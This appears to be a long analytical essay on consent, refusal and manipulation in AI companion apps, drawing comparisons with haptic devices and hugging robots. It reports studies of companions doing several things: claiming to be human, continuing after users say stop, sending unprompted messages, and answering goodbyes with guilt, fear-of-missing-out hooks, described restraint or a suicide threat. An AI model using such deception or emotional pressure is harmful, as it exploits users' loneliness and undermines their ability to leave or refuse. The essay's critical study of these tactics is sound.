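Accepting the terms at sign-up is the companion user's equivalent of switching on the device, but it is very weak as informed consent. TU Dresden's essay cites one study in which 98% of mobile app users did not read the terms, and a survey of students in which more than 60% did not. Reading them may not help much either. Rauh and colleagues reviewed the terms and privacy policies of five companion apps and raised urgent concerns about privacy, consumer protection and transparency. They also recorded 87 cases in the apps themselves where information was misleading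 or where the design hid or delayed important information.

Better drafting would not solve the whole problem. A person who signs up out of curiosity cannot know what a tender message from the character will mean to them six months later, just as nobody can know a new sensation before feeling it. The companies know little about this either. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, argues that companion services are a form of experimentation on people without their consent. "Experimentation" may be too strong a word for a company that is not studying the effects at all, but users still bear risks that nobody has been able to explain to them.

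Consent given at sign-up is hardest to extend to unprompted messages. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines how such messages arise in the code of 12 open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants built on the same mechanisms. A timer runs the language model while the user is away. The model may then update its notes about the user, write an entry about its own day or send a message. Assistants use these mechanisms to keep track of tasks. In companions, the relationship itself is more often sufficient reason to send a message, so the user's silence can prompt one.

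Feng and colleagues also found that how well a refusal works depends on where the developer puts it. If the program checks a setting before it sends anything, a user who has chosen no messages at night will get none. If the developer only tells the model in its prompt not to write at night, the model may misread or ignore the instruction. Companions also tended to store refusals with their records of the relationship, which leaves the model to interpret them. Users cannot tell from the conversation which design a companion uses. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it. Companies keep the code of commercial companions private, so nobody outside them knows which design is more common in the products most people use.

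People sometimes accept contact that a machine begins. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) tested an AI that spoke first while people browsed a content feed. Users rated its initiative 5.61 out of 7 for acceptability and felt no less in control than when they started the chat themselves. The AI waited until they had scrolled past about 20 items, then commented on their feed and offered options. Users could dismiss it with one tap. But two participants in an earlier stage of the research compared a more proactive version to someone looking over their shoulder.

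Companions can copy the timing and the dismiss button, but it is harder to make their messages as easy to ignore. People don't feel rude for dismissing a remark about their feed, whereas a message saying that a character has missed them invites an answer. If van Doorn is right about the obligation to react, the content of an unprompted message matters as much as its timing. A note that the user can leave unanswered is less intrusive than a question about where they have been.

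Some users want a companion that writes first. A woman might tell hers to message whenever it likes, as a partner would. Asking her permission each time would spoil what she asked for. Her consent is actual and deliberately broad, and ignoring it would be condescending. It reasonably covers affectionate messages at unpredictable moments. It does not obviously cover messages at three in the morning, or an explicit message while she is at work, because she may never have thought of those. The sleeve users' wish to customise suggests letting her choose the kinds of message and the hours once, and leaving the rest to surprise. The ten people whom Feng and colleagues interviewed had gone further. Each had built or modified their own companion, often adding the timer that activated it. Tapping "allow" on a notification request is a much weaker form of consent, especially if the same tap allows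 both billing notices and declarations of love.

### A change of register

In one of Sarathy and colleagues' examples, a restaurant host steps close to a guest and murmurs "may I?", and the guest holds out his arms to have his coat taken. That gesture would not excuse the host for then searching him. Both acts involve a stranger's hands on his clothes, but consent to one kind of contact does not extend to another that looks similar.

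The same holds for a companion that moves without notice from friendly talk to sexual talk, or from comfort to declarations of jealousy, because a user who agreed to the first has not agreed to the second. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, includes a user's account of telling the system to stop and getting the reply that it would continue. The researchers call this a recognisable violation of consent, and they worry that teenagers who practise intimacy with such a system may learn to treat a refusal as negotiable. Sometimes the problem begins before the conversation. Rauh and colleagues found character descriptions suggesting incest on Linky's opening screen, which new users see before they have chosen anything.

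For small increases in warmth, it seems right for a companion to follow the example of Cody's slow reach, proceeding gradually and watching how the user responds. A formal question would be absurd. But gradual escalation can also defeat consent, because each message may go only slightly further than the last until the user is in a conversation they would have declined at the start. Users can't see where a conversation is heading as they can with a robot's arm. At a major boundary such as the start of sexual content, a plain question outside the fiction is therefore safer than a hint within it. Adults who chose an erotic character during set-up have already answered that question and don't need to be asked again in each conversation.

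### Who is touching me, and for what purpose?

Barrow and Haggard think people may reasonably ask who is touching them during any digital touch. Consent is usually personal, so permission for one person to touch does not extend to another, and the device should make that person's identity available throughout the contact.

Some AI companions claim to be human when asked. In November 2026 Phillips asked seven chatbots on five platforms whether they were human, and only two acknowledged that they were not. A character on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". One on Nomi said it was definitely human but, when pressed, could not say whether it was an AI. Phillips published these exchanges as illustrations, so they do not show how common such answers are.

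There is an excuse for some of the false answers. One came from a Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde, and a user who opens a chat with Wilde presumably knows that he is dead, so staying in character is part of what they asked for. That excuse does not apply to the Nastia character, whose answer gives no sign of being fiction and could easily convince a lonely user. Even with Wilde, the app cannot reliably tell whether a user who asks is playing along or has started to wonder. Breaking character unnecessarily interrupts a game for a moment, which is less harmful than deceiving someone about whom they are confiding in. The app should therefore break character whenever the question seems sincere or the user's intent is unclear.

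Knowing that a sender is an AI does not fully identify it, because the character depends on a model and a company, and either can change while the name and face stay the same. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes a model update that altered the personality by which a user recognised their companion. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and Phillips warns that its users' conversations, some of them with very young people, could be sold or licensed. If consent is given to a particular party, people who confided in one company have not agreed to confide in whoever buys its assets. On Linky, Rauh and colleagues received unprompted messages and could not tell even whether the senders were AI characters or human users.

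The second half of the question is harder when a company profits from attention. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that companions ended each turn with a follow-up question. One man told his companion that he felt low, talked about it and said that its words had helped. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked him to describe the feeling further and said it had all the time in the world for him. Another user's companion asked him, as he left for school, to tell it that night how his day had gone.

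A caring friend might say the same things, and the questions may do the user good, but the company also earns more when he comes back. A message can serve both purposes, and readers cannot tell from the conversation alone which one shaped it. They would need to know what triggers a message and what result the company tries to increase, and only the company can disclose that. If it sends messages because people who receive them open the app more often, then "I missed you" gives a false reason for the contact, much as Cody's talk of cleaning did.

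Even a truthful disclosure may not weaken a companion's emotional hold. The ten women Feng and colleagues interviewed knew exactly why their companions wrote to them, and many had set the timers themselves. They still experienced the messages as the companion's own choice, reasoning that they had scheduled only the wake-up and the companion had decided to write. All ten had sought out these relationships, nine of which were romantic, so other users may react differently. But if people who built the mechanism can feel this way, a label telling users that they are talking to an AI will not by itself protect them from pressure in its messages. The label would at least let them make an informed choice about whether they want the contact.

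## Refusing and leaving

Ongoing consent requires a way to withdraw it, and with an AI companion this can take three forms. A user can refuse one kind of contact and keep talking, for example by telling a character to stop steering the conversation towards sex. They can end the interaction by saying goodnight, intending to return tomorrow. Or they can end the relationship, which usually means cancelling a subscription and deleting an account. A product may make one of these easy and another difficult, so being able to close a chat window does not show that users are free to leave.

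### The off-switch

Barrow and Haggard hold that a device that touches people should have an off-switch within easy reach, and that the person being touched should always control the switch, even when the designer meant the sensation to be pleasant. The switch should also let that person stop one unwanted sensation without giving up the whole device. People sometimes have good reason to surrender this control. A stick-shaker, which alerts a pilot to an emergency by touch, is useful because the pilot cannot shut it out.

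The switch matters more for a haptic vest, especially if the contact is continuous and covers a large area, than for a joystick, which the user can let go of. People may feel caught even when nothing is holding them. Barrow and Haggard mention ultrasound devices that create sensations in mid-air and whose field of stimulation can seem inescapable.

By this reasoning, a chat companion is closer to the joystick than to the vest, because the user can put down the phone. The company could therefore easily meet a rule that required only an off-switch. Engineers who build hugging robots have set themselves a stricter standard.

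### How a robot knows when to let go

HuggieBot 2.0 is a padded robot about the size of an adult, with an inflated torso and two arms that close around whoever hugs it. *The Six Hug Commandments* (Block, Christen and colleagues, 2021) sets out six rules for hugging robots. The last requires the robot to detect reliably when someone wants the hug to end, wherever their arms are, and to respond.

The robot has two ways of detecting that a person wants to end a hug. The first is a pressure sensor in an air chamber in the back of its torso, where people put their hands. The program averages the first 20 readings to set a baseline and treats a rise of 50 kilopascals as the start of a hug. When the person lets go and the pressure drops to 10 kilopascals above the baseline, the arms open. The second is a set of sensors that measure torque, or turning force, in the shoulder and elbow joints. If someone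 leans back hard enough to push the torque in any of these joints above 20 newton metres, the robot also releases them. A person can therefore get out by dropping their hands or pulling away, without having to find a button. The robot also has an emergency stop, and its arms are weak enough for a user to overpower.

In the experiment, 32 people each hugged the robot eight times. The hugs covered every combination of three features: starting when the robot saw the person approach, adjusting the arms to the person's size, and releasing on the person's signal. In the four hugs without the release feature, the arms opened one second after closing, so that people would notice they did not control the timing. Adjusting to size improved every rating except safety. Releasing on signal produced only small improvements, none statistically significant, although 17 of the 32 said they preferred it. They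 complained that the timed hugs ended too soon, with remarks such as "he didn't want to hug me!" No hug lasted longer than the person wanted, so the experiment did not test how people react when a robot holds on.

An earlier experiment did test this. In *Softness, Warmth, and Responsiveness Improve Robot Hugs* (Block and Kuchenbecker, 2018), 30 people, mostly engineering students, hugged a large research robot called the PR2 and pressed a sensor on its back when they had had enough. In three of each person's 12 hugs, the robot by design held on for another five seconds after detecting the press. During these hugs, 26 of the 30 asked whether the robot was working or remarked that it wasn't letting go. One worried participant pressed the sensor repeatedly. Afterwards, 21 people said that getting the robot to release them was a challenging part of the session.

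In their ratings, however, people scored the overlong hugs no worse than the hugs that ended on request on any of five scales, which included safety and comfort. They marked down only the hugs that ended too early. The comments support Block and Kuchenbecker's conclusion that participants preferred to control the duration, but the ratings do not. A later summary of the project, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *HuggieBot*, describes users as disliking hugs that were too short and too long equally, which also goes further than these ratings. Participants knew that they could stop the robot at any time by asking the experimenter, and this may have kept a worrying moment from becoming a bad experience. A company could similarly find that users rate an AI companion's clingy goodbyes as highly as clean ones and still have a product that alarms people when they try to leave.

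Robots can also hold on by accident. Campbell and Yamane (2020), in *Learning Whole-Body Human-Robot Haptic Interaction in Social Contexts*, used 121 demonstrations of hugging to train a robot to estimate how far a hug had progressed. As a test, they asked participants to go through the motions of a hug without touching the robot. The program stopped at the point where there should have been pressure and stayed there until someone cancelled the hug. *In the Arms of a Robot* (Block, Seifi and colleagues, 2022) reports that an experimenter had to free a trapped user.

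That robot's designers did not intend it to hold on, but they made its release depend on an event they had taken for granted. A release signal has to work when people most need it. Block and Kuchenbecker had foreseen a related problem and moved their sensor from the robot's chest to its back, because a person in a very tight hug might be unable to break contact with the chest.

### Saying no and staying

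By 2022 the HuggieBot group had expanded its six rules to eleven guidelines. The group kept the release rule, and a revised guideline dealt with refusal. A robot that starts the interaction should invite the person to hug, then wait to close its arms until the person starts walking towards it. Anyone who does not want a hug can refuse by staying where they are. Feng and colleagues found that companion apps, by contrast, can respond to silence by sending another message.

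Refusing only part of an interaction is harder in both fields. The eleventh guideline recommends that the robot occasionally squeeze, rub or pat the person without prompting during a hug, so that it seems alive and caring. Participants greatly enjoyed this. It seems fairly harmless, because they had already accepted the hug and the experimenter had told them they always controlled its length. But none of the guidelines provides a way to decline these gestures without ending the hug.

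*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes the same difficulty in conversation, drawing on interviews and chat logs from 16 young adults with romantic AI companions. One woman told her companion that she disliked how it turned every topic to sex. They argued, and it kept doing it. Another woman's companion became jealous when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she started calling him her "boy best friend". When she travelled to his city, the app sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else.

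Both women were still in these relationships at the time of the study. They wanted to keep the companion but stop one behaviour, which closing the app does not do. Barrow and Haggard's requirement that a switch can stop the relevant part of an experience would help them more. For a companion, this would mean a setting outside the conversation that blocks sexual content or jealous messages, so that the character cannot argue about it.

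### What companions reply to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye before they leave a chat. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, one of the oldest generative chatbots, and in about 12% of conversations in two datasets from newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and among the most engaged users the share passed 50%. Like falling chest pressure during a HuggieBot hug, a goodbye is a signal that software can detect, and the company can decide how to handle it.

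The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion, after which the researchers sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They ran 200 tests per app, each with a new account or a fresh conversation, and two of them independently judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

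The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives this figure for all 1,200 farewells and calls them real, but the share falls to 31% when Flourish is included, and nobody in the audit was trying to leave. Using machine-written messages kept the test uniform but meant that every user was new to the companion, so the rates could be higher or lower for people with months of shared history. On three platforms, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and other characters might have behaved differently. The audit also predates the experiments of May and June 2025, and the apps may have changed since.

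De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- Premature exit makes the user feel that they are leaving too soon.
- Emotional neglect implies that the departure will hurt the character, which may claim to exist only for the user.
- Emotional pressure to respond confronts the user with questions that seem to require an answer.
- Fear of missing out holds back something of interest, such as a selfie or one last thing to say.
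- Ignoring the goodbye means carrying on as though the user had not sent it.
- Physical or coercive restraint describes the user as unable to leave without the character's permission.

The most common tactic, premature exit, is also among the mildest. A friend might well say "You're leaving already?", and whether that counts as manipulation depends on the definition. About a third of the manipulative replies involved this tactic, so a stricter definition that excluded it would lower the overall rate considerably.

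The audit also does not establish that companies planned these replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, from training that favours engagement or from some side effect of training. The answer matters more for assigning blame than for choosing a remedy. Campbell and Yamane's robot trapped someone without anyone intending it, and a robot like that still needs a dependable way to release people.

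### Whether the replies work

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or a reply using one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could end the conversation with a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes. They received a bonus for the extra time but did not know about it in advance. The last column of the table comes from a later study with different participants.

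| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds in the chat afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
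| Physical or coercive restraint | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than the neutral goodbye did. The strongest was the fear-of-missing-out hook, in which Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing. The paper reports an increase of up to 14 times, but that figure is large because hardly anyone wrote again after the neutral reply. In absolute terms, the hook added about 80 seconds and three messages. Part of the difference also arose because the neutral reply closed the conversation, while anyone who wanted to hear the one more thing had to write back. An ordinary friendly question would have been a fairer control.

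Participants also rated how they had felt on reading the reply. Curiosity statistically accounted for some of the extra engagement after the hook. Anger accounted for extra messages and words under all five tactics but not for extra time, which suggests that people sent a quick protest and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. Guilt may still matter with real companions, because participants had met this one only 15 minutes earlier and few would feel they had abandoned it. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so the ratings cannot prove that the emotion caused the behaviour.

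The transcripts fit this account. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which the participant had written at least once more, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, the person was polite about it. One participant reassured Jessie, who had pleaded not to be left alone, that she had been "more than enough". People seem to have felt the same obligation to react that van Doorn suspected in remote touch. They stayed in the chat because they were being polite to a program they had only just met.

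Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hook again after conversations of either five or 15 minutes, and it worked equally well after both. Participants who received the hook were more curious than those who did not, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. This is a useful replication, though it comes from the same team.

In the last study, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional companion app and said how likely they would be to stop using it. Restraint and emotional neglect sharply raised their intent to quit, and pressure to respond raised it somewhat. The hook did not raise it, even though participants rated it more manipulative than the neutral reply. People were only imagining what they would do, so the exact figures mean little. The pattern is still worrying, because a company that tracked its cancellations would learn to drop the crude tactics and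 keep the most effective one.

### The hand on the arm

In the restraint condition, Jessie described grabbing the user by the arm, in text between asterisks, and then wrote, "No, you're not going." This is about as close as a text companion can come to a robot that will not end a hug.

In both cases, a person clearly signals that they want to stop and the machine holds on, so the person has to signal again. A participant kept pressing the PR2's sensor, and people told Jessie things like "You can't stop me". The usual measures of success don't show the problem in either case. Comfort ratings did not fall when the robot held on. The restraint message raised the average time in the chat from 16 seconds to 63, and an app's statistics would count the person who answered "Are you threatening me?" as an engaged user.

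Among those who replied to the message, 33% objected, the highest share for any tactic, and 13% were curious. But 44% were polite, including one who offered to return after eight that evening. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether these people were playing along, being kind or trying to leave without a confrontation.

The main difference is that text cannot physically hold anyone. The PR2's arms confined people whatever they thought of the robot, whereas Jessie's messages could keep people in the conversation only through how they took her words, and the button to end it was on the screen. One reason for the release rule, the danger of injury or physical confinement, therefore does not apply to text. The extra time is not comparable either. Someone held by the robot for five unwanted seconds had no choice, but someone who spent a minute telling Jessie off chose to write each message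 and was not a captive.

Letting users close the app meets only the minimum of the off-switch rule. People could escape from HuggieBot by overpowering its arms or using the emergency stop, but its designers also required it to respond to the ordinary signs that someone wants to leave. They did so mainly because they expected people to like the robot better, which is a weak basis for a limit. Barrow and Haggard's argument provides a stronger one. If a person has the right to control when contact ends, they should be able to end it in the normal way, without force or an emergency button. In a chat, that means saying goodbye. A user who has to shut the app on a pleading character can leave, but only by doing something that feels rude or cruel.

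Role-play makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose a user has written a story about a possessive vampire and enjoys it when the character seizes their arm at the door. The user asked for this, so a limit on companions has no reason to forbid it. But the app does need to distinguish between the user leaving the app and their character leaving a scene. A companion that responds to "I think I'll log off now" by grabbing the user's arm, as it might respond to "I walk to the door," is treating the user's real departure as part of the story.

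Some farewells will be ambiguous, and the app will sometimes end a conversation that the user wanted to continue. The hug experiments suggest that users will dislike this, since people disliked being released early. In a chat, however, the user can easily pick up the story where it stopped by writing another line, whereas someone who meant to leave has no equally simple remedy if the character ignores their goodbye.

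### Leaving for good

A hug from HuggieBot ends when the robot opens its arms, but after a user closes a companion app, the account remains, the subscription may renew and the character can still send notifications. Because the phone stays with the user, over weeks and months a companion resembles the vest more than the joystick.

Several people interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had trouble with this kind of exit. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Years later, she logged back in to find her old chats for the study, and the companion told her it had missed her. A man who wanted to leave Kindroid went back because its characters moved their faces and waved as if they were alive. Another woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, and it threatened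 to kill itself. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

Users create many of the characters on such platforms. A user created the one that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. The company may therefore never have written or approved anything like the threat, but it ran the service that delivered it, and only the company could have ensured that a break-up ended the exchange.

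*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* proposes the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship, benefiting the product at the user's expense. Its 16 participants were volunteers, and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their experiences. The interviews show that exits involving these patterns happen, but not how often.

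Some evidence also suggests that AI companions are not especially hard to give up. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming. However, the researchers had assigned people to the companion, and someone who sought one out and fell in love with it may find leaving much harder.

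Companies can obstruct an exit without any emotional language. De Freitas and colleagues cite research by Schaffner, Lingareddy and Chetty on how people delete social media accounts. Some sites required users to confirm the request by email or accepted it only from a desktop browser. Some kept the data indefinitely, creating what the researchers called "immortal accounts". Confirm-shaming, another common tactic, puts a label such as "No, I like paying full price" on the button for declining an offer. A companion can make this more personal, because the shaming can come from a character the user cares about.

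Dating apps offer a partial precedent, since they also earn money from people's wish for a relationship. Match Group used notifications about supposed romantic interest to draw people back or sell them subscriptions. According to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission now restricts the company's deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation. Simpler cancellation would also help users of AI companions, but it would not stop a character from pleading with them when they try to leave.

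Some friction is defensible when someone deletes an account, because deletion may destroy years of conversations. A plain warning that it is permanent can keep a user from doing it in anger. The warning should come from the company, use neutral words, and appear only once. A character that begs not to be erased makes the user feel responsible for a death without telling them anything new about the consequences.

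*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of discussions in five Reddit communities about AI companions, reports that no major platform has deliberately designed how a companion ends. It recommends explicit closure, so that users are not left with an ambiguous loss. Closure could comfort a grieving user, but a final conversation also gives the product one more chance to change the user's mind. A company can reduce this conflict by ending the subscription and notifications as soon as the user asks, then offering an optional farewell conversation before it erases the character.

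## Manipulation: influence through touch and through words

When an AI character begs a user to stay in a chat, it neither forces the user nor offers a good reason to stay. Philosophers place manipulation between coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about how much of the influence between the two qualifies. The dispute matters in practice for AI companions because the definition determines what a ban on manipulation would prohibit. Touch is a good test case because psychologists have spent decades measuring how a hand on the arm changes what people agree to, and roboticists have tried to reproduce the effect with machines.

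### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons but could still charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her or threaten to sulk. People commonly call all these tactics manipulative, yet each of the main definitions leaves some of them out.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking what was affecting them. People can allow for an influence they know about, but a hidden one steers them towards ends they might have rejected. The definition suits technology that can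 detect when a person is vulnerable. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could work out when teenagers felt insecure or defeated, though the company said it had never used this to target advertising.

The definition fits open tactics less well. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at secret guilt-tripping. That is hard to believe when a teenager nags for a new phone, since the parent knows exactly what is going on and may still give in. Some philosophers require only that the manipulator's intention be hidden. This covers the false friend but not the teenager, whose intention is obvious.

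Manipulation can also be defined as influence that bypasses reason. Read strictly, this definition is too narrow to be much use. It covers subliminal messages and hypnosis, at least as films portray them, but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still thinks about what to do. A looser reading counts every influence that is not a rational argument, so it would condemn ordinary behavior such as putting graphic warnings on cigarettes or wearing smart clothes on a first date.

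Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something of little relevance, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in all three ways. The account also explains guilt trips, which make people feel guilty without reason. It has trouble with emotional blackmail, because someone who threatens to sulk unless they get their way may really intend to do it, and then the other person is not mistaken in believing the threat.

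Those who see manipulation as pressure short of coercion use emotional blackmail as their standard example. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The doctor has not convinced the patient, who could refuse but would find it awkward. This account does not cover quiet deception, which puts no pressure on anyone, and most of its supporters say it describes only one kind of manipulation.

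Several philosophers define manipulation by joining the last two accounts with an "or". This covers most of the examples but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. Noggle's more recent answer, from 2025, is that both lead people to make mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure leads people to act against their own better judgment. But the doctor's patient may have sensibly judged that a good relationship with the doctor was worth taking a tablet, in which case the patient was pressured without making a mistake.

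Ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates consent, so a "yes" obtained by manipulation would not give the companion the permission discussed earlier. Susser and colleagues maintain that manipulation also undermines people's autonomy, but this is less certain. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that any loss of autonomy has to be shown empirically.

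### The Midas touch

In 1984, Crusco and Wetzel reported that waitresses received larger tips when they briefly touched customers on the hand or shoulder while returning their change. They called this the Midas touch. Other field studies found that a touch made people more willing to sign a petition, look after a stranger's dog or buy things in a shop. In *Increasing compliance with a request*, a woman asked 360 passers-by to fill in a questionnaire and touched them once, twice or not at all. Touch raised compliance, and two touches worked better than one. The effect was stronger when she asked men.

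These touches are often so slight that people don't consciously notice them, which makes the Midas touch look like a clear example of hidden influence. In the field studies, however, a waitress knows which customers she is touching and may also smile at them more or stand closer, and this extra warmth could account for part of the tip.

The largest recent synthesis of touch research, *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis* (Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024), pooled 137 studies, but it examined health, so it does not settle whether touch increases compliance. Its supplement reports a problem that also matters for the wider field. The median study of children and adults had only a 32% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and significant results from such small studies tend to exaggerate the effect's size.

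Touch alone may have little influence. Bregulla, Packheiser and colleagues (2026), in *Affective touch and face recognition*, showed 57 adults neutral faces while a hidden assistant stroked their forearm, rested a hand on it or did not touch it. The participants had to imagine the person on the screen was touching them. Touch had no significant effect on how trustworthy or attractive the faces seemed, although the evidence on trustworthiness was too weak to rule out an effect. Nobody asked the participants for anything, so the experiment is not a failed replication of the tipping study.

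### From a vibrating strap to a robot's hand

A machine can deliver the same touch every time, without an accompanying smile. Haans and IJsselsteijn made use of this in an experiment with an arm strap containing small vibrating motors. Their conference paper, *The virtual Midas touch*, reported that people helped more often after a vibration than without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The journal version, *The virtual midas touch* (2009), nevertheless concluded that people can respond to electromechanical stimulation as if it were touch. Van Erp and Toet cite the work as showing an effect about the same size as that of human touch, but an estimate can be that large and still be too imprecise to rule out no effect.

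Better evidence came five years later in *A virtual Midas touch?* (2014), which reports two experiments. The person asking for help knew who had been touched by the strap in the first but not in the second. Together with a meta-analysis, the experiments supported the idea that virtual touch has an effect similar to that of real contact. The second experiment is the important one because the person asking couldn't treat people more warmly for having been touched without knowing who they were.

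A bargaining game in the same year gave less encouraging results. Aalto University's *It matters who touches you when you make decisions* describes how players could apparently send a vibration or a tone with an offer of money, but the experimenters had randomised the offers, signals and replies. The lead researcher, Michiel Spapé, concluded that the legend of the Midas touch "isn't so shiny after all".

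The best-known positive result with robots comes from a 2011 study by Nakagawa, Shiomi and colleagues, in which a small robot asked people to do a dull task, dragging and dropping items on a computer. People continued significantly longer if the robot stroked their hand. They also found it friendlier than people who had no contact with it did. But the people it stroked first had to place a hand on the robot's, so they had already accepted some contact.

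Hoffmann and Krämer removed that step in *The persuasive power of robot touch*. They invited 49 students to talk to a robotic student counsellor, a humanoid NAO less than 60 centimetres tall, which an operator controlled from another room. Each student rested a hand on a box that supposedly measured skin conductance but was really there to keep the hand within the robot's reach. Nobody had told the students that the robot might touch them. For half of them, it leaned forward at four points in the conversation and patted the back of the hand three times. For the others, it made the same movement in the air.

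During the third pat, the robot asked whether the student would be interested in a course in business English. Of those who gave a clear answer, 17 of 21 said yes after a touch (81%), compared with 10 of 21 without one (48%). The paper reports 63% and 37%, but those are each group's share of the 27 students who said yes. The difference was statistically significant, but Hoffmann and Krämer left out six students who gave answers such as "maybe", along with a woman in the touch group who strongly disliked being touched. If all seven had been counted as refusals, the result would have fallen just short of significance. Excluding the woman also makes the finding harder to apply in a clinic, where some patients will dislike being touched as she did.

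The effect did not extend beyond that answer. When an experimenter dropped some papers afterwards, 13 of 23 students in the touch group helped, compared with 9 of 23 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Touch made no significant difference to how close the students felt to the robot, how they rated it or how satisfied they were with the conversation. The touch group reported feeling somewhat better, but on only two of 13 questionnaire measures, by a lenient one-sided test.

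| Robot's touch | Behaviour measured | Difference from no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes the hand (Nakagawa and colleagues) | Time spent on a dull task | Longer |
| Touches the arm while the person receives unfair offers of money (Fukuda and colleagues) | Response to the offers | None in behaviour, though brain activity linked to unfairness was weaker |
| Rests a hand on the shoulder during a frightening film (Willemse and colleagues) | Donation to the Red Cross at the robot's request | None |
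| The same, with people who had got to know the robot | Donation to robotics research and extra time in the laboratory | None |
| Pats the hand during counselling (Hoffmann and Krämer) | Stated interest in a course | More likely to say yes |
| The same | Helping the experimenter | None that was statistically significant |

Hoffmann and Krämer suggest that touch did not increase helping because the robot did the touching but the experimenter needed the help. That cannot explain the first donation result, because the robot itself made that request. A better explanation may be that donating takes money, while saying that a course sounds interesting commits a student to nothing. On present evidence, a robot's touch can sometimes win a small, immediate favour, but nobody has shown that it can change an important decision.

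### The same effect as a benefit and a danger

Van Erp and Toet see influence as much of the point of touch technology. They expect people to feel closer to machines that touch them and to find them more trustworthy. The favourable effects of human touch they list include sticking to a course of medication and spending more in a shop. They also count unnoticed influence among the ethical risks, but this risk comes from the same effect as the benefits. For example, a pat might make a patient take a tablet without knowing why.

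The difficulty is clearest with trust. A robot's soft hand is no evidence of whether the robot gives good advice or what its owner does with the patient's secrets, so trust based on it is unsupported. In an online video study that Howcroft and colleagues summarise, 332 people watched a robot speak to someone either kindly or sharply. A pat on the back made the sharp words seem fairer. Shiomi and Sumioka, in *Social Touch in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), compare touch to "an amplifier in relationships", which makes a liked robot more welcome and a disliked one worse. Their book has chapters on robot hugs that encourage people to disclose personal matters and on praise that motivates people more when accompanied by touch. A therapist could use both effects, and so could a company that collects personal data.

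A chatbot cannot touch anyone, and the figures for touch do not carry over to text. But social signals may still affect people who know they are dealing with a machine, whether the signals come through touch or text. Hoffmann and Krämer build on research by Clifford Nass and others in which people gave more polite answers when a computer asked about its own performance, but denied treating the computer as a person when asked about it. If such reactions are partly automatic, knowing that a companion is software gives only limited protection against its influence.

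### Need, jealousy, flattery and sales

Companions often express needs. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, one woman said that when she told her companion each morning that she loved him, he asked again and again whether she really did or was only using him. When a man complained that he was tired of studying, the conversation turned to what his companion needed from him. Some users found such turns unnatural but still comforted the machine. One participant reasoned that a companion that had become emotionally invested might be afraid of being ignored. On Noggle's account, this belief makes the display manipulative, because the user's concern rests on a fear that there is no good evidence present companions have.

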